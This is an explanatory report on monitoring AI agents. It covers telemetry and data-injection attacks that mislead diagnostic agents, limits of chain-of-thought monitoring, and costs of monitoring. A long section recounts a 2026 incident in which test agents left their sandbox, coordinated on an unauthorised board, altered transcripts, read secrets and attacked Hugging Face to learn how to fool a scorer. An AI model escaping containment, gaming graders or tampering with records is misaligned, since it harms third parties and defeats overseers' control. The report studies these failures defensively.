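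Forough and colleagues name six open problems. Verifiers need a way to combine attestations across a chain of delegation between agents. Shared agent memory needs hardware isolation, and the protocols between agents need to carry attestation evidence. Timing and similar side effects can leak information while a model generates text. Protecting graphics processors adds substantial overhead for large models. It is unclear how attestation evidence should meet regulations such as the EU AI Act. They conclude that some of the hardware is mature enough for specific uses, but that no widely established framework integrates it across a whole agent system.

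Attestation also doesn't show whether the attested program behaves well. An attested harness would still pass a malicious invoice to the model and record a false "sent" from a compromised email tool. Attestation is most useful for a small logging program that rarely changes. For an agent that installs new packages every day, it would be hard to determine which measurement the verifier should expect.

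### Hostile text in the logs

Even an accurate log can be dangerous for a language model to read, because outsiders choose many of the strings that services record, including file names, request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that a model analysing such logs should treat them as untrusted input, like a web page. A hash chain doesn't help because it preserves the attacker's text exactly.

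Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether planted telemetry could mislead agents that diagnose faults in computer systems (*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, first released in 2025). The attacker could use only a web application's public interface, and used it to plant telemetry containing a plausible but false explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy, such as reverting to a vulnerable version of a program. In 180 trials across three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three kinds of remedy, the agents proposed the attacker's remedy 90% of the time on average. Another model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

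Ordinary prompt injections, which directly tell the model what to do, failed every time in the setting that was otherwise easiest to attack. False evidence worked because it fitted the agent's assignment. Some agents added correct details about the server to the false diagnosis, which could make it more convincing to a human reviewer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, but *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.2 in simulated office and banking tasks. Planted false data succeeded about half the time, while planted instructions almost never worked.

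Pasquini and colleagues' defence identifies, before deployment, which parts of each log entry outsiders can write. It replaces those parts with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the entry. When the team repeated the attacks with this protection, none succeeded, and the agents diagnosed faults about as well as before. The defence can miss a field that nobody identified during setup, and it doesn't stop an attacker who can add a malicious tool to the agent's toolbox. The team didn't test it against attackers who had studied it.

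This approach works because diagnosing a server fault rarely depends on text from users. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to carry over to AI systems that investigate security incidents, but they didn't test any. The defence would be harder to apply to a monitor that watches agents, because prompts, web pages and tool results are often the evidence. If the operator replaced an invoice's text with a label, the monitor couldn't find a malicious instruction in it. A reasonable compromise is to check recipients, permissions and data volumes with fixed rules, and to send the text to a model that has no tools and can't close an alert on its own.

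### Who holds which records

Different companies often run the model, the agent and its tools, and the agent's mistakes may affect yet another company. Each has part of the evidence. The table shows what evidence each usually has when the model is closed and the tool is remote, though contracts and settings can change this.

| Party | Records it usually holds | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
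| Model provider | Prompts and replies, full reasoning, server state, customer's account | What the tools really did, and what happened on the customer's machines |
| Deploying company | Harness traces, processes, network traffic, approvals, configuration | Full reasoning, and processing inside the provider or the tool |
| Tool operator | Requests received, its own processing, connections to further services | The user's request and the other text the model read |
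| Affected third party | Requests to its own systems, with source address and account | Which agent and model acted, for whom and why |

The affected third party is in the weakest position. If an agent breaks into a supplier's server from a rented cloud machine, the supplier's log shows an address that belongs to the cloud provider. It may not show that an AI was involved. To find out who gave the agent its task, the supplier needs help from the cloud provider and then from the agent's operator, who may by then have deleted the records or have legal reasons not to share them.

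The deploying company has a similar gap with remote tools. When an agent uses an outside PDF reader, for example, only the reader's operator knows where the files went. Even when logs exist, shared accounts and servers can make it hard to tell who was responsible for an action. In Zhao's example, the agent logged three emails from an account, but the mail gateway recorded four. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so the gateway's record doesn't establish that the agent did.

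Some of the provider's hidden state can affect what an agent does. Model servers often store intermediate computations from earlier in a session to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on openly available models in which the harness abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the prompt, but the server kept the stored computations. These leftover computations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. A customer who operates the server can look for them. If a commercial provider hides them, the prompt in the customer's log doesn't fully explain the reply. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness at least record that the state was unavailable.

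A standard trace can miss activity even inside the company's own harness. Shah and Kathrotia ran 120 tests with deliberate faults, such as a summary that dropped a user's rule or an old approval that the agent reused. OpenTelemetry's generative-AI spans exposed 23% of the faults, and their own fuller records exposed 98%. They designed both the faults and the records, so the 98% probably overstates how well their records work. The 23% is easier to believe because the standard spans have no fields for most of what went wrong.

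Most of the precautions in this section don't work for unregistered agents. Nobody expects a heartbeat from an agent that isn't in the inventory, and it has no sequence numbers that could show a gap. An operator has to look for it by comparing the inventory with outgoing connections, newly issued tokens and bills from model providers. An agent that an employee runs on a personal account and a home computer would appear in none of these until it logged in to a company system.

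### Gaps in multi-agent systems

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) catalogues 193 threats in nine categories, including timing and monitoring. Several entries describe records that exist but that nobody can view together. One agent's trace might show three tool calls and another's four, with no screen showing the combined sequence. A reviewer could approve each part without learning that together they move customer data outside the company. Summary screens can also hide important detail by reducing a long chain of operations to "Analyze data", as can approval screens that describe a direct change to a production database as "Update customer record".

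The catalogue also includes attacks that alter an agent's reasoning or choice of tools but leave its final answer looking harmless, so a monitor that reads only final answers would miss them.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks (sets of guidance, not software) against the list. The two weakest areas were non-determinism, where the same input can lead to different actions, and data leakage. They state that no framework covers most of any category, yet they give the best one, from the security foundation OWASP, an overall coverage of 65.3%. Both claims can be true only if they measured coverage differently for each, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

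The list names possible threats to check but doesn't show how often any of them occurs. A generative model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, one certified professional reviewed them at the first stage, and the literature survey for individual threats was still under way at publication. An operator can use the list to notice a missing record, but not to decide which gap to close first.

### How reliable is the chain of thought?

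An agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the agent. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) notes that models often follow a planted hint while concealing that they used it. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. Written reasoning can also be incomplete because the model did part of the work internally without writing it down.

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this problem has a limit, because a model has to write down intermediate steps when a harmful task is too complicated to work out internally, and a monitor can read those steps. Their evidence came from one family of models, and the 2026 paper repeats and extends their tests on eleven models. Reading the steps gives the least protection against simple acts, such as adding an extra recipient to an email, because the model doesn't need to write down steps for them as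 it may for a long intrusion.

Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, and that Astra can complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. Google DeepMind has since described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. If developers penalise a model during training for writing about bad intentions, the problem can get worse, because the model may learn to hide those intentions without changing its behaviour.

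Operators should therefore use reasoning text to flag suspicious agents, but not to clear them. A passage about getting around a restriction is a good reason to investigate. If network records show an agent sending invoices to an unknown server, operators should investigate even if its reasoning looks harmless.

Customers of closed models often can't read the model's full reasoning. Davies and Bearman consider some of the developers' reasons for withholding it legitimate, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend that developers give qualified outside evaluators access and publish five indicators, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much it improves detection compared with monitoring actions alone. When they audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company had reported all five indicators, though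 each had been reported by at least one. Most of the published results came from the companies' private tests, which customers can't repeat.

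## What did monitoring catch and miss in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had left out several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and nobody told the agents to attack another company.

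Both companies had sensors at several layers and later published what they found. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before either company knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August. The technical report gives dates and times for most events, and the shorter account quotes the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined records at OpenAI and describe what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

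### Eight weeks of signals

The "package server" in this table is an internal OpenAI service that agents fetched software from and also used, without permission, as a message board. The last column is a judgement about which record could have led to a different conclusion.

| Date | Signal and layer | Who saw it | What they concluded | What could have changed the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
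| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access (other agents, network) | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | Reasoning from other runs, which would have shown many agents doing the same |
| June 27 | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond (network) | A security tool, then on-call staff | The sweep came from an ExploitGym run, which could continue | The package server's log of new administrator accounts |
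| July 5 | An outage of the package server (tools) | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Someone had taken over the server, so it needed rebuilding | The findings from May and June |
| July 11–13 | The intrusion (operating system, identities, cloud account) | Hugging Face | An AI agent system of unknown origin was responsible | The agents' transcripts, which OpenAI held |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI | OpenAI might be an affected customer, so it asked about its data the next day | The name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records, if staff had found it by then |
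| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls (identities) | A security tool, then responders | Agents in ExploitGym were misbehaving, with no known link to Hugging Face | A list of the credentials the agents had collected |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files (identities) | Both companies | They were probably investigating the same incident | Nothing further |

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions an alert at OpenAI during the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating several signals, using a system in which a language model sorts security telemetry. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. About two-thirds of the agents' recovered actions fell on the weekend of July 11 and 12, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline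 of the intrusion*. Staff may therefore not have seen some early signals until they returned on Monday, although the disclosure doesn't mention this.

The companies connected their investigations almost by chance. OpenAI's responders found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The companies had no trace ID in common, so the credentials and names served as shared identifiers.

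OpenAI finally found the agents through an identity record, which supports the TechRadar contributor's objection that October's US guidance should have listed identities among the layers to monitor. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, at 14:43, including sensor credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

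### Reasoning without a monitor

OpenAI already used models to monitor agents' chains of thought. This monitoring covered many training runs of its most advanced models and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident, even though the agents in those evaluations had the fewest restrictions.

OpenAI stored the agents' reasoning but failed to examine it. Some of it was explicit. One agent that found the message board and declined to take part wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking." An operator who checked only whether telemetry was arriving would not have noticed the problem.

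Stored reasoning from training also contained earlier signs. OpenAI searched it after the incident and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as a run that contributed to the research model went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more common during that run. OpenAI's accounts don't make clear whether its monitors covered the run at the time. If they did, either the monitors missed the trend or nobody acted on it.

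### Findings that stayed separate

By July 5, people at OpenAI had seen most of the pattern. The May team had seen an agent on the message board and had forbidden internet access. The June responders had traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the same server.

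OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, so staff rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access. The rebuild also erased the board. Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC and had a new board by the afternoon of July 8.

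Trace IDs would have done little to prevent this, because the investigations were not linked to each other. OpenAI needed a shared case file in which the July responders could search for the server's name and find the reports from May and June. They might then have asked why agents kept returning to the server, as well as how the agents had got in.

### Alerts without escalation

On June 27, the responders correctly linked a network alert to a particular evaluation and to the agents' messages. On-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

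OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The port sweep may have looked like part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. Snowflake's reviewers found that most of their flagged sessions were authorised work, and people who see many such alerts learn to expect an innocent cause. The package server's account log would have been much harder to explain away, because agents had created two administrator accounts on the server the evening before, and the test gave them no reason to control OpenAI's own infrastructure. The minimum set of records proposed earlier includes changes to permissions, and a rule that raised an alert on any new administrator would have been simple to write.

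OpenAI's August technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter account from the same month says they "should" have. The second wording seems fairer, because by July 5 the company had found that someone had taken over one of its own servers, yet it restarted the evaluations two days later.

### Would reasoning monitors have caught it in time?

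In both documents, OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is plausible. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and the first confirmed disclosure from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 on July 11. A monitor could have raised an alert at any point in those three-plus days, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the alert, so nobody outside the company can check the exact lead time.

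The claim is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess it, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, and they didn't see the company's report before publication. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but doesn't say whether this claim was one of them.

The claim is weaker still because the monitors now in use may have been improved with the incident in mind. For its review of past runs, OpenAI raised the monitors' recall, the share of bad cases they detect, on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It doesn't say how many of those improvements are in the monitors now in use. If they include them, detecting the same incident again is a poor test of how they would perform on a new one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters a great deal for a test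 like ExploitGym because nearly every agent in it is planning an attack of some kind, and a monitor that paged staff about all of them would also have raised the alarm in time.

Paging someone would have helped only if they had acted on the page. Staff investigated an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. A reasoning monitor would have given them better evidence, since an agent's statement that it is leaving its task is harder to dismiss than a port sweep. But a responder who believed odd behaviour was normal in hacking tests might still have waited.

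The retrospective check is good evidence that the stored reasoning contained enough to detect this incident, but weak evidence that stored reasoning would be enough to detect a future one, especially if the model involved writes down less of its reasoning.

### Reconstructing the incident from stored records

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

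The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the main message board, which yielded more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The reasoning text also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In a technical timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred from the agents' activity that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many believed their task was impossible, and they had already found a way to produce the expected answer, but they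 mistakenly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

To check how complete their records were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that their transcripts cover agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and contain a little over 90% of that activity. Some of the rest was lost when agents' workspaces reset, which erased recent entries. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

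Agents had altered some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave them. A separate log of processes, recorded outside the agent's workspace, could settle the question.

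The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they can't rule it out.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it played down plainly malicious behaviour. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

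OpenAI also set the investigation period, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May observation and the July 19 alert. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the July rebuild. Readers have to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's account of the early signals and how staff handled them.

According to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. It took them from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine and matched them with its own server logs. Its staff obtained the outside logs while stopping the intrusion, but a more careful attacker might have erased them. The count covers only the actions the company could recover, and it decoded most, but not all, of the hidden commands.

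Commercial models refused to process the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. It advises others to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident. Running the model locally would also keep stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI held the evidence about the agents' reasoning, but Hugging Face published a detailed account first. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' openness in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later.

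### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is setting a common monitoring baseline so that all its research environments record identity activity, network activity and control-plane actions. It is adding sensors on the host machines to detect programs that gain higher privileges or behave unusually. It is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alert when someone accesses them, and automated tests of whether the controls still work.

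The largest change is that OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

OpenAI also announced two 30-minute limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the staff who are paged then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

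If both periods ran to their limit, the pause would come an hour after detection. On July 19, staff began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. A pause within an hour would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the periods start only when a monitor detects something, so the limits don't help with activity that no monitor covers.

The new rule about pausing may matter more than any of the new sensors. A severe alert now stops the run unless someone can show that the alert is false, whereas in June the run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. This makes the false-alarm rate more important, because every unresolved alert interrupts an experiment, and staff under pressure might start dismissing alerts too quickly.

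OpenAI is also writing criteria for when staff must escalate. These will include unauthorised coordination between agents, so they would have covered the May observation. The failure to connect the early findings has the least developed remedy, because the plan is less specific about how a team handling one alert will learn about earlier ones.

Several of these changes were still unfinished in August. OpenAI was building a tool to halt evaluations across the company, and another to end them automatically if nobody answered a page. In October, NDTV Profit reported on OpenAI's classifiers for internal activity. These could help with models that write little down, if OpenAI also runs them on the research workloads it left unmonitored in July.

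## What does monitoring cost in speed, computing and money?

OpenAI's new rule requires a monitor to read every run in which an Astra-class model uses tools. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, OpenAI also monitors all tool use by Astra's outside customers and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

Monitoring uses resources at four stages: capture, transport, storage and analysis. Sensors use processor time to capture records and can slow the agent. The records then go to a central store, where they are kept and where software and people search them. Monitoring software can also break the system it runs on, which is rare but sometimes causes very large losses.

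### Capture

AgentSight and AgentLoupe are the two kernel-based systems that link an agent's prompts to its actions on the machine. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three jobs, running each job three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues timed similar jobs over five runs, comparing AgentLoupe with AgentSight and with a version of AgentLoupe that captures events but doesn't pass labels between processes and files.

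| Test | Task | Time without sensors | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, no label passing | AgentLoupe, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight's (3 runs) | Understand a code repository | 128.0 s | +3.4% | | |
| | Write code | 22.5 s | +4.9% | | |
| | Compile | 92.4 s | +0.4% | | |
| AgentLoupe's (5 runs) | Understand a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| | Write code | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
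| | Compile | 23.0 s | +1.7% | -0.1% | +7.7% |

The abstract of the AgentSight paper gives the overhead as less than 3%. The average across three tasks was 2.9%, but two of the tasks exceeded 3%.

These differences are small enough for chance to affect them. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, whose speed varies from minute to minute, and it may take more turns on one run than another. AgentSight's 4.9% slowdown on code writing is 1.1 seconds, which a slightly slower reply from the model could explain. In one comparison, compilation finished 0.1% faster with the sensor than without it, which is presumably noise. Neither paper reports how much individual runs varied, so the figures support an estimated slowdown of a few percent but not a ranking of the tasks.

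Label passing does seem to slow the tasks down. The difference between the last two columns is about 3 percentage points for understanding a repository, 5 for writing code and 8 for compilation. Bao and colleagues' statement that compilation keeps this delay to a minimum is true in seconds (1.8, compared with almost 5 for each of the other tasks), but compilation had the largest delay as a share of running time. Compilers open and write many files, and AgentLoupe has to look up or store a label for each one.

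*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) gives more careful measurements for kernel sensors in general. The tests ran ordinary server workloads ten times after ten warm-up runs, at a fixed processor speed. Recording each new network connection added 0.8–1.7% to processor time, depending on the type of eBPF program, and recording each new process added 1.0–1.3%. Recording each new file added 7–9% in a test that wrote 50,000 files. An agent that installs packages or builds software creates many files, so its overhead may be closer to 7–9%.

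These percentages are increases in processor time, which don't always delay the agent, because the processor has time to spare while the agent waits for a model's reply. On a shared server that is already busy, the sensor reduces how much other work the machine can do. Each of Houssel and colleagues' sensors also recorded only one kind of event. Most eBPF programs need a second probe to find out whether the operation succeeded, and the percentages above exclude the processor time this probe adds, which the researchers measured separately.

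Checking each event takes very little time. Galletta measured about 240 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for a policy with one prohibition and 295 for one with twenty. Rules that depend on earlier events take longer, at about 19 nanoseconds for each fact the monitor has to look up. At 250 nanoseconds per event, a machine that checks 100,000 events a second would spend 2.5% of one processor core on the checks. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review of published systems, reports that rates above 100,000 system calls a second approach the limits of eBPF and force operators to sample or use a second method. It also reports overheads below 1% for simple packet filtering and 3–6% for tools that inspect content or combine several stages of analysis.

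Blocking takes longer than recording if the decision involves a program outside the kernel. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a sensor that took 23 microseconds on average to decide whether to allow a system call, roughly a hundred times Galletta's figure. The average slowdown was still below 2.5%, as measured by the sensor's developers.

A person using an agent probably wouldn't notice any of these delays. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's Codex and measured the time each call spent outside the tool itself, such as waiting for approval or starting a shell. The median was 0.13 seconds and the average 1.11 seconds. Even a delay of 23 microseconds is less than a five-thousandth of the median, although a single tool call can trigger thousands of system calls.

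Tracing inside the application adds even less time relative to the task. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured an OpenTelemetry tracer on a range of research, coding and general-purpose agents, and found that it added 0.1% to the time per request. The requests often lasted minutes, so a delay of a tenth of a second would be a tiny percentage of the total. The tracer didn't record the arguments of tool calls, which would be useful for security monitoring.

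### Transport

XPerf's tracer sent about 5 kilobytes a second over the network for each request in progress. A thousand simultaneous requests would produce 5 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office network could carry. The trace collector used less than 5% of a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, and wrote 80 kilobytes a second to disk. Recording the content of prompts and replies, as numbered tokens, added 250 kilobytes a second, which roughly quadrupled the amount written.

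Agents produce records in bursts, so average rates are a poor guide to how large the buffers should be. AgentLoupe reserves a 64-mebibyte memory buffer for captured text and limits each piece to about 128 kibibytes, so the buffer holds roughly 500 pieces of the maximum size. If several agents send long prompts while the program that empties the buffer is busy, the buffer could fill within seconds. The operator then has to accept lost records, set aside more memory, or make the agent wait until there is room. A system that must keep every record will therefore slow its agents down at the busiest moments, even if its average overhead is close to zero.

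### Storage

The volume of stored text depends heavily on whether the operator keeps every prompt in full. As described earlier, a harness usually resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds k new tokens, the first prompt contains k tokens, the second 2k, and prompt number n contains n·k. A log that stores every prompt therefore contains

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2 tokens.

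If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a log that stores the full context at every turn contains 10.1 million tokens after 100 turns, while a log that stores only the new text contains 200,000. After n turns, the full log is (n+1)/2 times as large, which is 5.5 times for a task of 10 turns and 50.5 times for one of 100.

Standing instructions and tool descriptions add to the total because every prompt repeats them. If they come to 10,000 tokens, they add another million over 100 turns. Growth slows once the harness begins shortening the conversation to fit the model's limit. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, a task of 1,000 turns could produce at most 200 million tokens of logged prompts, compared with about a billion if the conversation were never shortened.

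XPerf's traces, which included prompts and replies, averaged 4.6 megabytes per request. Long prompts can make a trace large even when an agent makes relatively few model calls. The largest trace, at 27 megabytes, came from a research agent called DeerFlow, which made only about 15 model calls per request but sent almost 39,000 tokens in a typical prompt. Another research agent made nearly 70 calls per request, but its largest trace was less than half that size.

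An operator can avoid the repetition without losing information by storing each message once, under its hash. The record of each model call then contains a pointer to the previous call and the hashes of any new messages. If the harness shortens the conversation, the logging software records the new starting text in full. An investigator can rebuild any prompt exactly by following the pointers. Logging only the new messages is easy for software in the harness, which already tracks them, but a gateway receives the whole prompt each time and has to compare it with earlier ones to find what is new.

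Shah and Kathrotia keep text out of the main log altogether. Each record has identifiers for the session and step, hashes of the input and output, and labels for how far the harness trusts the content and how sensitive it is. Where an investigator might need the full text, the record also has a pointer to a separate store with stricter access. In their tests, records averaged 524 bytes, and the median time to produce one ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds across eight kinds of record. At that average size, a task with a thousand records takes up about half a megabyte, and a million such tasks a day would add about half a terabyte daily.

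As a compromise, the tracing tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* stores a short preview of the prompt alongside its hash in the record of a model call. Someone searching the log can see roughly what the prompt was about without opening the full text. But a short preview will usually miss an instruction on page nine of an invoice, and once the operator deletes the full text, no one can recover it from the hash or the pointer.

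Agents that operate a screen need far more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots for a thousand steps takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. A harness can often fetch a command's output or a file again, but not an image of a web page that has since changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only the relevant part of each screenshot, or only what changed from the previous one.

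Storage prices vary with the provider, the region and the speed of access, so this estimate uses assumed round figures. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a day like the one above, each with 100 turns and 2,000 new tokens a turn, storing the full prompt at every turn takes 404 gigabytes a day at four bytes per token. Storing only the new text takes 8 gigabytes.

| Monthly cost, at assumed prices | Full prompts | New text only |
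|---|---|---|
| Plain storage, kept for 30 days, at $0.02 per gigabyte per month | $242 | $5 |
| A searchable log service, at $0.50 per gigabyte received | $6,060 | $120 |

The model also has to process all 10.1 million tokens of every task, which costs about $303,000 a month at an assumed 10 cents per million. That price is low to allow for discounts on repeated text. Even the most expensive way of storing the text would then add only 2% to the cost of running the agents.

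Storing text records is therefore probably affordable for any company that can afford the agents, so one common complaint about the cost of monitoring looks overstated. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call would find the cost of keeping and processing the records impractical, but they give no figures for storage. Their argument is stronger for processing, because the company would have to pay to run a model that reads all those records, just as it pays to run the agent.

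### Analysis in two stages

Using a second model to check everything the first one reads and writes can add substantially to the cost, even if the second model is much smaller. Anthropic estimates that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%. If a monitor rereads the whole record of a long task after every turn, the total amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of turns, as does the total size of the logged prompts.

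The usual way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to work on object detection in images by Viola and Jones in 2001, in which a fast first test rejected most parts of the picture. If the cheap check costs c1 per item, the expensive check costs c2, and the cheap check flags a share f of the items, the average cost per item is

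c1 + f·c2.

For example, a company might have a million exchanges a day to check. A model that reads each one carefully costs 1 cent per exchange, or $10,000 a day. If a simple classifier costing 0.01 cents per exchange checks them all first, and the model reads only the 5% it flags, the total is 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 cents per exchange, or $600 a day. The model accounts for $500 of this, so further savings would have to come mainly from flagging fewer exchanges.

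Flagging fewer exchanges also means missing more attacks, because the careful model checks only what the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 90% of attacks and the careful model recognises 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of attacks. An attacker also needs to fool only the cheaper classifier. Operators therefore set the classifier to flag generously and use the careful model to clear the false alarms.

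Running the second check only on traffic that the first one flags saves little when most of the traffic looks suspicious. In a hacking test like ExploitGym, a classifier that detects attack plans might flag almost everything, so the operator would pay for both checks on nearly every run. To save money there, the first check would have to flag something that is rare even in a hacking test, such as a connection to a machine outside the test.

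Two-stage checking also reduces delay when the agent has to wait for a verdict. *Agent-Sentry* first applies fixed rules and a small classifier to the recorded sources of each action, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per task. A language model judges only the cases that remain unclear, which made up 3.1% of decisions in the tests. Each judgement takes about 1.2 seconds, so sending every action to the model would add 2.4 seconds to an average task, which has two actions to check. The combined system adds 0.073 seconds on average. Most users would notice no delay, but a few would wait more than a second.

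The alternative is to let the action go ahead and check it afterwards. *Exstill* describes how OpenAI does this with a model called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what the model examines, and sometimes runs it separately from the main system so that users don't have to wait. This suits actions that someone can reverse, such as an edit to a file with a backup, but a check that finishes ten seconds after a payment may be too late.

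Human review is usually the last and most expensive stage of monitoring. If automatic checks send 0.1% of 100,000 daily tasks to reviewers and each takes ten minutes, review takes almost 17 hours a day. Doubling the share to 0.2% might require very little extra computing but would require about two more full-time staff. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people who work in security operations centres experience burnout, and that the volume of false alarms causes analysts to miss real ones. They add that a reviewer may need to know the business as well as security, for instance to judge whether an agent's decision about a new bank client was defensible or discriminatory.

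### From 23% to about 1%

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it cut the cost of one kind of monitoring. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The classifiers focus mainly on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

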